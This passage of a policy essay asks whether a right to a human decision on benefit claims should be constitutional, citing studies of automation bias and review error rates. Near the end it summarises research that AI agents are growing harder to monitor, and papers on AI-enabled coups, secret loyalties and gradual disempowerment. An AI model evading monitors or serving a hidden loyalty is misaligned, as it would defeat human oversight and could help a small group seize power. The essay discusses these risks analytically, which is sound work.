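Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has moved in the opposite direction. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, issued it in 2019 for federal departments and can change it without consulting Parliament, so it is no more entrenched than the American memoranda. A department must fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places each system on one of four levels. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse.

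A 2023 revision extended the directive to decisions inside the government, such as those about federal employees, and required departments to publish a peer review, or a summary of it, before launching a system. The board revised it again in June 2025 and gave departments a year to adapt existing systems. The rule on final decisions stayed in place each time, although AI had become far more capable and cheaper since 2019.

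Whether a human must decide a case like Joan's depends on a questionnaire that the department answers itself. If the department treats a stopped disability benefit as a brief, reversible inconvenience, the system is classed as level II and no human has to make the decision. It is also unclear how well departments comply. In 2024 a team led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario listed about 300 automated tools in the federal government, when departments had published fewer than thirty assessments, although the directive does not cover every tool on the list. The directive has also not yet been tested by a change of governing party, which ended M-24-10, because the Liberals have governed Canada for as long as it has existed.

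Legislatures have tightened rules too. Finland in 2023 and Italy in 2025 used ordinary statutes to adopt the limits on automated administration described earlier. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end the account of someone who works through an app. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. No law can authorise an exception to that rule, so a courier for a delivery platform now has a firmer claim to a human decision than a disability claimant has under Article 22. Over a longer period, the GDPR improved on the 1995 directive.

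### What a few cases can show

Nobody has listed the oversight rules that existed in a given year, such as 2015, and recorded what became of each, so nobody can say how often statutes erode. The known cases are also skewed, because campaigners and law firms write about provisions that have been rewritten and rarely about those that parliaments leave alone. The cases do show that legislatures and governments can easily weaken oversight when they want to, and that some have wanted to within months of creating it.

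These cases give less support to the claim that cheap automation is the cause. Brazil's veto and Robodebt fit it well, but the American change came with a new administration, and the AI Act's delay followed from unfinished standards. Canada and the United States are harder to explain this way, because both used executive rules that were equally easy to change and faced much the same technology, yet they moved in opposite directions. Party politics explains that difference better than the price of software. For Joan, though, a safeguard that depends on who wins the next election may be nearly as unreliable as one that erodes.

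The first premise fits the evidence if it says only that ordinary law leaves oversight exposed and that some governments take advantage of this. That is a reason to make oversight harder to remove, but it does not show that the protection belongs in a constitution. Article 22 has so far kept its wording in the EU without a constitutional amendment, because changing it involves 27 governments, the Parliament and the Commission. Until Britain left the EU, the article was protected from the British Parliament in the same way.

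## Do constitutional rights change what states do?

The EU's procedure for changing its laws has so far preserved the wording of Article 22, but Joan Pettifer also needs her agency to obey it. The second premise of the argument for entrenchment covers both points. Researchers have tested these points on other rights, using data on most of the world's constitutions. Their findings are discouraging for a right like Joan's, though less so where an organisation can defend the right in court.

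### How long a clause lasts

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, assembled data on the constitutions of most independent states since 1789 and estimated how a constitution's risk of ending depends on its age, its design and outside events. Many constitutions are short-lived. The University of Illinois's summary of the book gives a median lifespan of nineteen years, while the publisher's gives nine. One likely reason for the difference is that constitutions still in force have no final age yet, so the median depends on how one counts them.

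*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) found that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions, and treated ambitious leaders as a principal threat. The same team's later book adds that constitutions last longer if they are easier to amend, more detailed, and written by more groups. A constitution that nobody can amend gives its opponents a reason to replace it altogether.

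A clause on human decisions would probably last longer than these averages suggest in Germany or Portugal, whose constitutions are 77 and 50 years old. A new constitution may also copy the old one's rights. But ordinary law can last too. France has restricted decisions based on automated profiles since 1978, more than twice as long as the higher estimate of how long half of all constitutions survive, and has kept the restriction through several rewrites of the law.

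A parliament can also remove a clause and leave the rest of the constitution alone. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), found that a country's amendment culture predicts constitutional change better than its formal amendment rule does. They defined this culture as "shared attitudes about the desirability of amendment" (quoted in *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*) and measured it by how often the country had amended its previous constitution.

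A country's amendment rule alone is a poor guide to how often its constitution changes. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* describes an older comparison that placed Germany and Japan among the countries whose constitutions are hardest to amend. Germany has amended its Basic Law more than sixty times since 1949, while Japan has never amended its 1947 constitution.

By this measure, however, the United States has a frozen culture, because nobody amended its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. Amending the Articles required the consent of all thirteen state legislatures, and proposals to let Congress levy import duties failed when single states held out. The lack of amendments reflects this rule at least as much as attitudes to change. So the finding is weaker than it sounds, although Germany and Japan would be hard to explain without something like culture.

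*Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* also points out that amendments are easier to pass when the politicians whose votes are needed want similar things. A two-thirds rule protects the official who checks Joan's file only while more than a third of parliament wants to keep that official. Portugal's parliament reached a two-thirds majority in 1997 to loosen the constitution's data clause. If the large parties on both sides want to cut spending on clerks' salaries, they have the votes to remove the protection.

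Many democracies do not try to make their constitutions permanent. *Constitutions Unentrenched* (Versteeg and Zackin 2016) uses data from national and state constitutions to show how far practice has moved from the theory of a short, rigid text. According to Linos's summary of their argument in *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, citizens can also control a government through a detailed constitution that they update often. A clause in such a constitution could specify what Joan's official has to check, and a later majority could revise it as the software changed, so it would not bind anyone for long.

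### Promises and practice

*Sham Constitutions* (2013), by David Law and Mila Versteeg, compares what states promise with what they do. Law and Versteeg coded fifteen rights in 729 constitutions from 188 countries, and took their evidence of practice mainly from a dataset of scores for governments' human rights records from 1981 to 2010. Their own score for each country is the share of its promised rights that it respects. A country that promises ten of the rights and respects six scores 0.6, while one that promises two and respects both scores 1.

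Sudan had the worst record of keeping its constitutional promises, followed by Zimbabwe, according to Law's summary in *Uganda at 50 and the problem of “sham constitutions”* (I-CONnect, 2012). Law concedes that countries which promise little do not score badly, however they behave. The score therefore measures whether a state keeps its promises, not how well it treats people. If Joan's country adopted a right to a human decision and ignored it, its score would fall, though she would be no worse off. Linos reports that Law and Versteeg also found states less likely to uphold social and economic rights than civil and political freedoms, which is discouraging for benefits claimants.

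Adam Chilton and Versteeg then asked whether adopting a right changes a government's conduct. Their book *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020) covers 194 countries from 1946 to 2016. Its main test is an event study, which Dyevre (2023) describes in *Empirical Constitutional Studies*. The event study compares a country's record before and after it adopts a right with the records of similar countries whose constitutions did not change over the same eleven years. The book also uses a survey of 200 constitutional experts in 100 countries, case studies of five countries, and experiments in Turkey and the United States.

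Countries treated people measurably better after adopting the freedom of religion or the rights to unionise and to form political parties, but not after adopting rights to free speech, free movement, education or healthcare, or a ban on torture. In *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, Chilton and Versteeg call the first group organisational rights because people need an organisation to exercise them. They had already proposed this distinction in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), a study of six political rights.

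Their explanation is that a government can usually ignore its constitution unless people punish it for doing so. Citizens first have to agree that the government has broken a rule, and then enough of them have to act together. A union or a church helps with both, since it can tell its members that the government has done so and assure them that others will act too. Telling people about a constitutional rule does much less. In the experiments Dyevre describes, telling Turkish respondents that a ban on Wikipedia violated their constitution, and American respondents that torturing terrorist suspects violated theirs, barely changed support for either measure.

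Chilton and Versteeg also reject the comparison with Ulysses. They think constitutional rights are more like speed bumps, which slow a determined government without stopping it. Linos adds that a delay can sometimes end a project. Even a short delay might be enough for Joan if an auditor used the extra months to test the payroll link and found the claimants who share a name and birthday with someone else.

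Linos doubts, however, that vague constitutional wording helps people agree on when the government is at fault. She compares it to a traffic rule telling everyone to drive on whichever side is safest. Claimants could more easily tell whether an agency had broken the rule "no disability benefit stops until an official has examined the file" than whether its software served the freedom of the individual, as the Greek proposal requires of AI.

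### The problem of cause and effect

Countries' circumstances affect which rights they adopt. A state that already respects a right has little to lose by adopting it, so the clause may have had no effect on its good record afterwards. Geneva, for example, already had a data protection commissioner and a constitutional article on data misuse before it added a right to digital integrity. Other states adopt rights just after a dictatorship falls, as Portugal did in 1976. Their records then improve mostly because the dictatorship and its police are gone.

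An event study can account for trends that countries share. If international pressure improves the treatment of prisoners everywhere, the comparison countries improve too, so the study does not attribute that improvement to the new clause. But the method cannot separate a clause's effect from that of something else that happened in the same country at the same time, such as a revolution. Dyevre considers the book's evidence the strongest so far, but warns against treating it as settled until others have replicated it, since researchers cannot randomly assign constitutions to countries.

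Chilton and Versteeg (2025), in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, counted how many of 102 rights each constitution contained, for up to 198 countries between 1946 and 2018. The median country had 24 of them in 1946 and 44 in 2018. They compared these counts with the Human Rights Score, an index of how governments treat people. Countries at the 90th percentile for number of constitutional rights scored about half a standard deviation worse than countries at the 10th.

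They then followed 96 new constitutions. The quarter with the most rights led to scores about a third of a standard deviation lower than the rest. The researchers suggest that a long list gives a government excuses, because it lacks the resources to honour every right and can violate one in the name of another. In Russia, whose 1993 constitution is among those with the most rights, Vladimir Putin's government invoked religious freedom and the protection of children and families to restrict free speech and gender equality.

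An agency could make the same kind of argument against Joan. It could argue that software serves claimants' rights to social security and equality by paying most of them sooner and treating like cases alike, while a slow official would violate those rights. In *Utopian Constitutionalism*, Dixon and Landau also include digital rights among the newer rights in ambitious constitutions, and warn that such projects can turn utopian.

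But people in badly governed countries may also demand more rights when they write a constitution, which would produce the same pattern even if the rights themselves did no harm. Chilton and Versteeg believe that long lists of rights do cause harm, but admit that their data cannot prove it. Voters do not share this worry. Chilton and Versteeg surveyed 4,046 Chileans shortly before the 2022 referendum on a draft constitution with an unusually long list of rights. Of those asked directly, 76.8 per cent thought that more constitutional rights were better, though voters went on to reject the draft.

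None of this research measures the separate effect of a right to data protection, digital integrity or a human decision. The eight rights in the 2020 book do not include privacy, and the 2025 paper counts rights without separating out the digital ones. This research therefore offers no direct statistical evidence on whether such clauses change what agencies do, and the newest clauses are too recent to provide any. An event study that needs five years of data after adoption could not include Geneva's clause before 2028. Portugal's article is old enough, but researchers would also need a yearly rating of how each state handles personal data, comparable to the ratings they use for torture.

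### Who would bring the cases

If the finding about organisations carries over, a right to a human decision is badly placed to change what states do. Each claimant exercises it alone, usually once, and often while ill or short of money. Claimants whose payments stopped because of the same false match do not know one another, and they cannot learn that they have anything in common from a letter that reads "change in circumstances". Girardi's lawsuit over his brain data is not typical, since he had sponsored the constitutional reform himself. Someone other than claimants like Joan will probably have to enforce the right.

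In the EU, the obvious body to enforce such a right is the data protection authority. It can order an agency to stop using a system without waiting for a complaint, as Austria's authority did with the employment service in 2020. But its job is to enforce data protection law, which would not include a separate constitutional clause on human decisions unless a statute added it. The state it supervises also pays for it. The GDPR lets each country decide whether the authority may fine public bodies, and Germany has ruled out such fines. A regulator also does not always side with the person affected, and in the SCHUFA case Hesse's commissioner supported the company.

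Unions have money, lawyers and members who expect something for their dues. The Houston teachers won their settlement through their union. Dutch unions have gone further and acted for claimants. FNV, the largest union federation, joined several civil rights groups in suing the Dutch state over SyRI, a system that combined government files to find likely benefit fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The groups did not have to find a claimant whom the software had wrongly flagged.

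A union of benefits clerks would have its own reason to defend human decisions, but its interests would only partly match Joan's. It would oppose replacing 200 clerks, but it would have much less reason to object if the clerks stayed and pressed "confirm" 400 times a day. It might well oppose an audit of how often they overrule the machine.

Claimants sometimes have a strong organisation too. Germany's Sozialverband VdK has more than two million members and represents them in disputes over pensions and disability benefits. Linos explains that unions and churches keep their members by offering them concrete benefits, while a human rights group can offer its donors little more than a thank-you note and some address labels. VdK resembles a union in this respect, because its members joined to get help with the kind of letter that Joan received.

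Campaign groups without such a membership have still brought some of the most important cases, including GFF's challenge to police data analysis in Hesse and the Belgian challenge to the passenger data system. These cases are consistent with Chilton and Versteeg's finding, which is an average over 194 countries, many of which harass such groups. A lawsuit before independent judges doesn't need the crowd that a protest does, but it needs a good lawyer and an admissible claimant, and the claimant can be hard to find. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a non-profit body can act for Joan if she asks it to, but each state decides whether it may act without her request. The Albanian deputies who challenged Diella failed because they lacked a claimant whom the court would hear.

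An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, may be the best enforcer where the constitution allows direct challenges to laws in the constitutional court. Spain's constitution has told the legislature to limit the use of computers since 1978. In March 2019 its ombudsman challenged a new provision that let political parties collect people's political opinions from the internet, and the Constitutional Court struck it down that May. Portugal's 2022 judgment on phone data also followed a request from the ombudsman. Neither ombudsman had to show that the law had harmed their office or anyone in particular.

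Most ombudsmen can only make recommendations. Their findings can still be influential, as in 2019, when a deputy ombudsman in Finland concluded that the tax administration's automated decisions lacked the legal basis that the constitution requires. But a government that has budgeted for the savings from automation can ignore a recommendation.

### Bills that change before the vote

A defender of entrenchment can reply that much of a clause's effect comes before there is anything to litigate, so counting lawsuits would miss it. If ministry lawyers advise that a bill to automate disability decisions would breach the constitution, the minister may drop the bill or restore an official's role in the decisions, and the issue never reaches a court. Finland's constitutional committee reviews bills for such breaches in public.

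Chilton and Versteeg measured how governments treated people, not the number of lawsuits, so the reply does not refute their results. If constitutional rights had quietly improved bills on speech or movement, the ratings should have improved too, unless the change was too small to register. A change could have been missed this way because many of the ratings have only three grades.

A better answer is that automation differs from some of the abuses in their data. Police officers can torture a suspect without new legislation, but a ministry that wants software to decide benefit claims often needs a bill, which gives its lawyers a chance to object. This is a reason to expect a clause on human decisions to have more effect than a ban on torture, though it remains a guess until someone compares ministries' first drafts with the bills they sent to parliament.

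It also fails when an agency can automate under powers it already has, or thinks it has. Australia's Robodebt began without a bill, so parliament had nothing to review. Joan's agency could have added the payroll link in the same way, as an update to software it already used.

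## What a human overseer adds as AI improves

If a constitutional clause works as its supporters hope, Joan Pettifer's agency cannot stop a payment until an official has examined the file. How much she gains depends on what the official adds. The third premise of the argument for entrenchment is that human oversight stays worth having as AI improves, and people give at least four reasons for believing this. An official may catch the software's errors, answer for the decision, treat the claimant with respect, or refuse to carry out an unlawful order. Better software weakens some of these reasons much faster than others, and nearly all the research concerns the first, catching errors.

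### How well people catch errors

Governments made human oversight a standard safeguard largely without checking whether it worked. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidelines and similar documents that call for it. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasized that officials have discretion to depart from the software, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. The documents rarely cited evidence that people could oversee the software effectively, and the few that cited any research mostly did so out of concern that people trust software too much.

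In the studies Green gathered, some people trusted automated systems too much and others overrode them badly. Police officers in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from risk scores, typically to detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better and overrode many of their system's errors. These studies predate today's AI models, but they are mostly evidence about people, who have changed less than AI has.

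Officials do not always defer to machines. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants assessed teachers with the help of a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more inclined to follow the prediction when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the prediction's supposed source.

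The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such bias. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal made officials more wary. If so, the effect may not last. The result also shows only that participants trusted the algorithm no more than they trusted an expert, and they may trust experts too much.

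The EU's Joint Research Centre tested what people do when software discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned a few euros depending on how a chosen applicant had done in an earlier task. About a third worked alone, another third had recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had recommendations from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

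The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, and it shifted their choices against women and Italians. But they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, and they did no better with it than without it. They therefore failed to stop the discrimination and lost much of the AI's accuracy. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the work for the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

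Online experiments that pay participants a few euros poorly reproduce the pressures of a job, where disagreeing with the software can be difficult. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, a 2026 paper on algorithm registers, discusses a scenario about Avola, a decision-support tool that, according to its register entry, leaves the final say to caseworkers. One participant pointed out that the entry could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might have too little time to disagree, and might have to write a report for quality assurance staff to check every time they departed from the tool's advice. If Joan's clerk needs a minute to press "confirm" and half an hour to justify refusing, his record will look like automation bias whatever he thinks of the software.

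The EU's AI Act does little about such pressures. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 requires the system's provider only to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the one psychological bias the Act names. The agency also contributes to the bias, because it sets the workload. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty will be hard to enforce, because for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased person would have decided.

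What a person contributes also depends on how good the software is. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

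In one set of experiments, an AI spotting fake hotel reviews was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent, and people with the AI scored 90 per cent. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment. Giving people explanations of the AI's output, or its level of confidence, made no significant difference on average.

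*Humanwashing* goes too far in inferring from this that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. The losses are relative to the AI working alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from a strong AI than from a weak one. Combined decisions can therefore keep improving while the person's own contribution turns negative. The losses are still a problem for the third premise, because in more than 95 per cent of the systems studied a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a clause requiring approval would demand. The experiments also date from before mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks.

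### When review adds errors

The same reviewers can be useful one year and harmful a few years later. If software decides 100,000 claims and gets 3 per cent wrong, it makes 3,000 errors. Officials then review every decision. They correct 40 per cent of the errors, which removes 1,200, but they also spoil 1 per cent of the 97,000 right decisions, for instance by misreading a payslip, which adds 970. Errors fall to 2,770, a modest gain for reviewing 100,000 decisions.

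Then a better version of the software errs in only 1 per cent of claims. The same officials now correct 400 of the 1,000 errors but wrongly overturn 990 of the 99,000 right decisions, leaving 1,590 claimants with a wrong decision.

Review breaks even where the errors it corrects equal the errors it adds. If *e* is the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *s* the share of right decisions that they spoil, this happens when *ce* = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives

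*e* = *s* / (*c* + *s*) = 0.01 / 0.41 ≈ 2.4 per cent.

| Software's error rate | Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,000 | 1,200 | 970 | 2,770 |
| 2.44% | 2,440 | 976 | 976 | 2,440 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 400 | 990 | 1,590 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 40 | 999 | 1,059 |

The correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change matter most. If a system has an error rate of 1 per cent and reviewers wrongly change one correct decision in a hundred, they must catch 99 per cent of the errors to break even. If they catch only 40 per cent, they break even if they wrongly change about one correct decision in 250. Michigan's system was so bad that almost any reviewer would have improved its results, but few agencies will buy software like that now.

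The 40 per cent and 1 per cent figures are invented, and better tools could improve both rates. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check whether a court may order a debtor to pay when the debtor has not replied. The assistant raised the reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than a quarter. Reviewers made 62 per cent fewer errors about the balance owed and 48 per cent fewer about the debtor's address. If an assistant like this let Joan's officials catch 60 per cent of errors and spoil 0.3 per cent of right decisions, they would be useful until the software's error rate fell below 0.5 per cent.

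### What the sum leaves out

Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves, although the calculation assumes that the share stays the same. A new version may compare social security numbers and so eliminate the mistake in Joan's file, which a clerk could also have spotted. The remaining errors would be in cases that are hard for everyone, such as a claimant whose illness comes and goes. If the catch rate fell to 10 per cent because software and officials err on the same files, the break-even point would rise to about 9 per cent.

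People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for an object missed it 7 per cent of the time when half the images contained it, and 30 per cent of the time when one in a hundred did. A clerk who finds an error in only one of every thousand files would probably miss an even larger share.

Reviewers are most useful when their mistakes differ from the machine's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems. Mixed groups were more accurate than either alone because people and machines tended to make mistakes on different cases. But these groups pooled separate diagnoses, whereas a clerk who opens a file with a score at the top sees the machine's answer before forming his own. Knowledge from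 outside the system helps too. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a study based on interviews in the British public sector, one participant described a social worker who found that an AI summary of an assessment contained something completely different. If she had not read the summary, her client might have received the wrong care.

The calculation also assumes that officials review everything. Suppose that software with a 1 per cent error rate stops 5,000 of the 100,000 payments, 600 of them wrongly, and fails to stop 400 that it should have. Officials who review only the 5,000 stopped payments, with the same skill as before, correct 240 of the wrong stops and wrongly restore 44 payments. Errors fall from 1,000 to 804, whereas reviewing every file would raise them to 1,590. Reviewing only the stops reduces errors because 12 per cent of those decisions are wrong. Such high rates of wrong flags are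 common when software looks for something rare, such as fraud, and most of the flagged air passengers in the CJEU's case were also false matches.

Choosing the files well is therefore a large part of oversight. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes this point after an experiment on how a system routes its outputs to reviewers, though the experiment covered one model and one task and did not test the reviewers. If the software chooses the files, reviewers never see the errors it fails to flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this problem for American food benefits. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could detect, and people corrected 80 per cent of those, 17 jurisdictions met a target for payment errors by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it when they added ordinary review. With perfect detection, the numbers were 21 and 27. These results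 depend on assumed rates, but they show why an agency with good software might still review some files that nothing has flagged.

The agency can also use those files to measure the software's accuracy. It cannot know whether the error rate is 3 per cent or 1 per cent until people have carefully checked a sample, and a random 2,000 of the 100,000 claims would be enough to distinguish the two. So even when reviewing every file does harm, the agency still needs people to check a sample to find that out.

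Counting errors also treats them as equally serious. Someone whose disability payment is wrongly stopped can lose her home, while a wrongly continued payment costs the state some money that it may recover. If parliament considers one wrongful stop as bad as ten overpayments, it will want officials to keep reviewing stops long after review no longer reduces the total number of errors.

The sum leaves out deliberate misuse. If a minister orders the threshold lowered from 0.80 to 0.50 in the towns that voted against the government, the software will apply the new rule without error.

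Finally, AI systems may become harder to check as they become more accurate. The calculation treats software as something that returns right or wrong answers, but AI agents carry out long tasks in many steps and may misbehave along the way. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models before their release. An agent is monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. The monitor is usually another AI model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. The institute found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

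Joan's payroll match is far simpler than these agents, and a clerk can check it by comparing two records. But if her agency handed whole cases to an agent that collected the evidence, weighed it and drafted the letter, an official reading the file would see only what the agent had put there. The institute's finding is a reason for governments to keep people in charge of such systems, but also a reason to doubt how much those people will notice.

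### Someone to answer for the decision

Software can write Joan a letter of reasons, but however accurate it becomes, it cannot lose its job, face a parliamentary committee or pay damages. One person interviewed for *Fault Lines* did not think AI should currently make decisions that affect benefit payments or claims. Others saw colleagues accept its output without much reflection and wanted a human to be clearly accountable. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, because a person can hardly answer for conduct that no one could examine.

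But a person can answer for a decision without having approved it. A minister answers for 100,000 decisions made under a rule that she signed, and she is a better person to question than a clerk because she chose the rule. Having a clerk approve each decision may even make it harder to hold the right people to account. Green warns that oversight policies let agencies and vendors push responsibility for a system's failures down to its operators. If Joan's stopped payment became a scandal, the agency could discipline the man who pressed "confirm", even though he had little over a minute for her file and no say in how the software matched names.

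Green would instead require the agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval before using the system. This oversight applies to the agency's choice to automate, and it is no less useful when the software improves.

### Treating the claimant with respect

Some philosophers think a claimant is owed a human judgement even if a machine would reach the same result. Green cites Reuben Binns, who holds that individual justice needs a person wherever a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. An official can notice that the rule's authors never thought of a case like Joan's, and decide that this should count. Green also cites surveys in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them, and thought its decisions less fair than a human's.

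The surveys are from 2018, and attitudes may have shifted since more than a billion people began using AI. The philosophical argument is also somewhat weaker now. A program that compares names and birthdays cannot consider unusual circumstances, but a language model can read Joan's three-page letter about her fatigue and ask sensible questions about it. The remaining argument is that, out of respect for Joan, any refusal should come from someone who could fall ill too. Many people will find that persuasive, but it is hard to see how a clerk who spends a minute on her file shows her that respect.

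Not all claimants want a human involved. Someone who must describe incontinence to get a benefit might much prefer a form that no human reads. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has argued against a general right to a human decision. Respect for claimants seems to favor giving them a choice, like the opt-out in the American memorandum of 2024, over imposing one rule on everyone.

### Officials who can refuse

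A ruler who wants to break the law needs other people to do most of the work, such as soldiers to occupy buildings and clerks to stop payments. Any of them can refuse, stall or call a journalist. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this check. If software can do the work of soldiers and officials, and obeys whoever heads the institution, a small group could seize or keep power with very little cooperation from anyone else. They also worry about AI systems with secret loyalties, and about a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful models.

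*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is plotting. States have served their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, governments have less reason to care what people want, even if nobody intends this and elections go on as before. Officials are only one part of this argument, but theirs is the role that a clause on human decisions could preserve.

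South Korea provides a recent example of the check. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but its members met and voted within hours to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, the judges credited the resistance of citizens and the passive way soldiers and police had carried out their orders, which machines that obeyed Yoon would have carried out fully.

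Suppose a government orders its benefits agency to stop disability payments in towns that voted against it. If 200 clerks have to carry out the order, one of them may send it to a newspaper, whereas perhaps four people would know about a line in a configuration file. German law also requires a civil servant who doubts that an order is lawful to tell a superior and, if the order stands, the next superior up. If that person confirms the order, at least three people have had to take a position on it, and the official must normally obey unless the act would be a crime or violate human dignity.

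Officials mostly obey, but they can still restrain a ruler if enough of them might speak out that the ruler cannot count on their silence. Replacing 200 people with four makes that silence much easier to arrange. Officials who do object may not stop the harm in time. Robodebt ran for years although staff had complained about it. In the Netherlands, an in-house lawyer advised the tax authority in 2017 that it had treated parents in a childcare benefits case unlawfully, and her managers did not act on the advice. Her memo later became important evidence, but the parents had waited years by then.

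Officials can also refuse to carry out good laws. After the US Supreme Court ruled against racially segregated schools in 1954, many officials in the South obstructed the ruling for years. A check that depends on officials' consciences protects whatever those officials believe in. Defenders of the refusal argument can answer that courts and parliaments have far more ways to deal with stubborn officials than with a ruler who no longer needs officials. That seems right for attempts to seize power, but it is less convincing for ordinary policy, where a minority of clerks could obstruct a reform that voters had chosen.

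Another objection is that AI systems could refuse too. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build systems that follow the law and will not help with a coup. Such a system might be more dependable than a frightened clerk, and it would apply the same standard in every office. But whoever controls the system may be able to retrain it, changing its behaviour in every office at once, whereas a ruler has to win over or replace human officials one by one. Outsiders would also have to verify that the system would refuse, and the UK institute's results suggest that such checks are getting harder.

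None of this shows that Joan needs a reviewer on her own file, because a person can refuse an unlawful order only if they recognise it, and a clerk handling a single case may not. In April 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the US Social Security Administration had entered more than 6,000 living immigrants in its records as dead, which can cut a person off from wages, benefits and bank accounts. A senior executive who oversaw the agency's technology staff had objected that the plan was illegal, and the agency forced him out of his office. He could object because he knew about the whole list, whereas a benefits clerk who opened one of the files would probably have assumed that the person had died.

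## How entrenchment can backfire, and wording that limits the harm

A clause that assigns an official to every file costs the same each year but achieves less if officials catch fewer errors as software improves. The fourth premise of the argument for entrenchment is that the benefits of such a rigid rule continue to outweigh its drawbacks. Nobody has measured those drawbacks for a right to a human decision, because constitutions have rarely contained one. The evidence comes from older clauses that aged badly, ordinary statutes with similar wording, and proposals that legislatures have rejected or shelved.

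### Duties that outlive their purpose

Since 1876 Colorado's constitution has required each house of the legislature to read every bill aloud in full on two different days, unless all the members present agree to skip it. The framers wanted to prevent hasty legislation. In March 2019 the Senate was considering a 2,023-page bill reorganising the law on professions. Senator John Cooke insisted on a full reading, although he was one of the bill's main sponsors. Two staff members read for about three and a half hours. The Senate's secretary then had several computers recite different parts of the bill at once, at about 650 words a minute, for about four hours.

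Cooke and two colleagues sued. In *Markwell v. Cooke* (2021), four of the Colorado Supreme Court's seven judges held that the noise did not count as reading the bill. By then the reading requirement did little to prevent haste, since every senator could open the bill on a screen. It mainly let any single member hold up the chamber, because one proper reading, at two minutes a page, would have taken 67 hours.

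A clause requiring an official to decide every benefit claim could also become harmful as software improves. Once the software is good enough, officials who review every claim will spoil more decisions than they correct, and parliament could not drop the requirement without amending the constitution.

Amendments can be slow even when hardly anyone defends the old text. Article 13 of the Dutch constitution protected the secrecy of letters and, from 1983, of the telephone and telegraph, but it did not mention email. The Tweede Kamer's *Voorstel van wet* (1997) was the first bill to change it. A Senate committee unanimously asked the minister to withdraw the bill, and he did so in *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (1999). In the explanatory note to a later bill, the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2014), the government called the list of protected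 media anachronistic, since almost nobody used the telegraph any more. The change became law through the Staatsblad's *Wet van 6 juli 2022* (2022), twenty-five years after the first bill.

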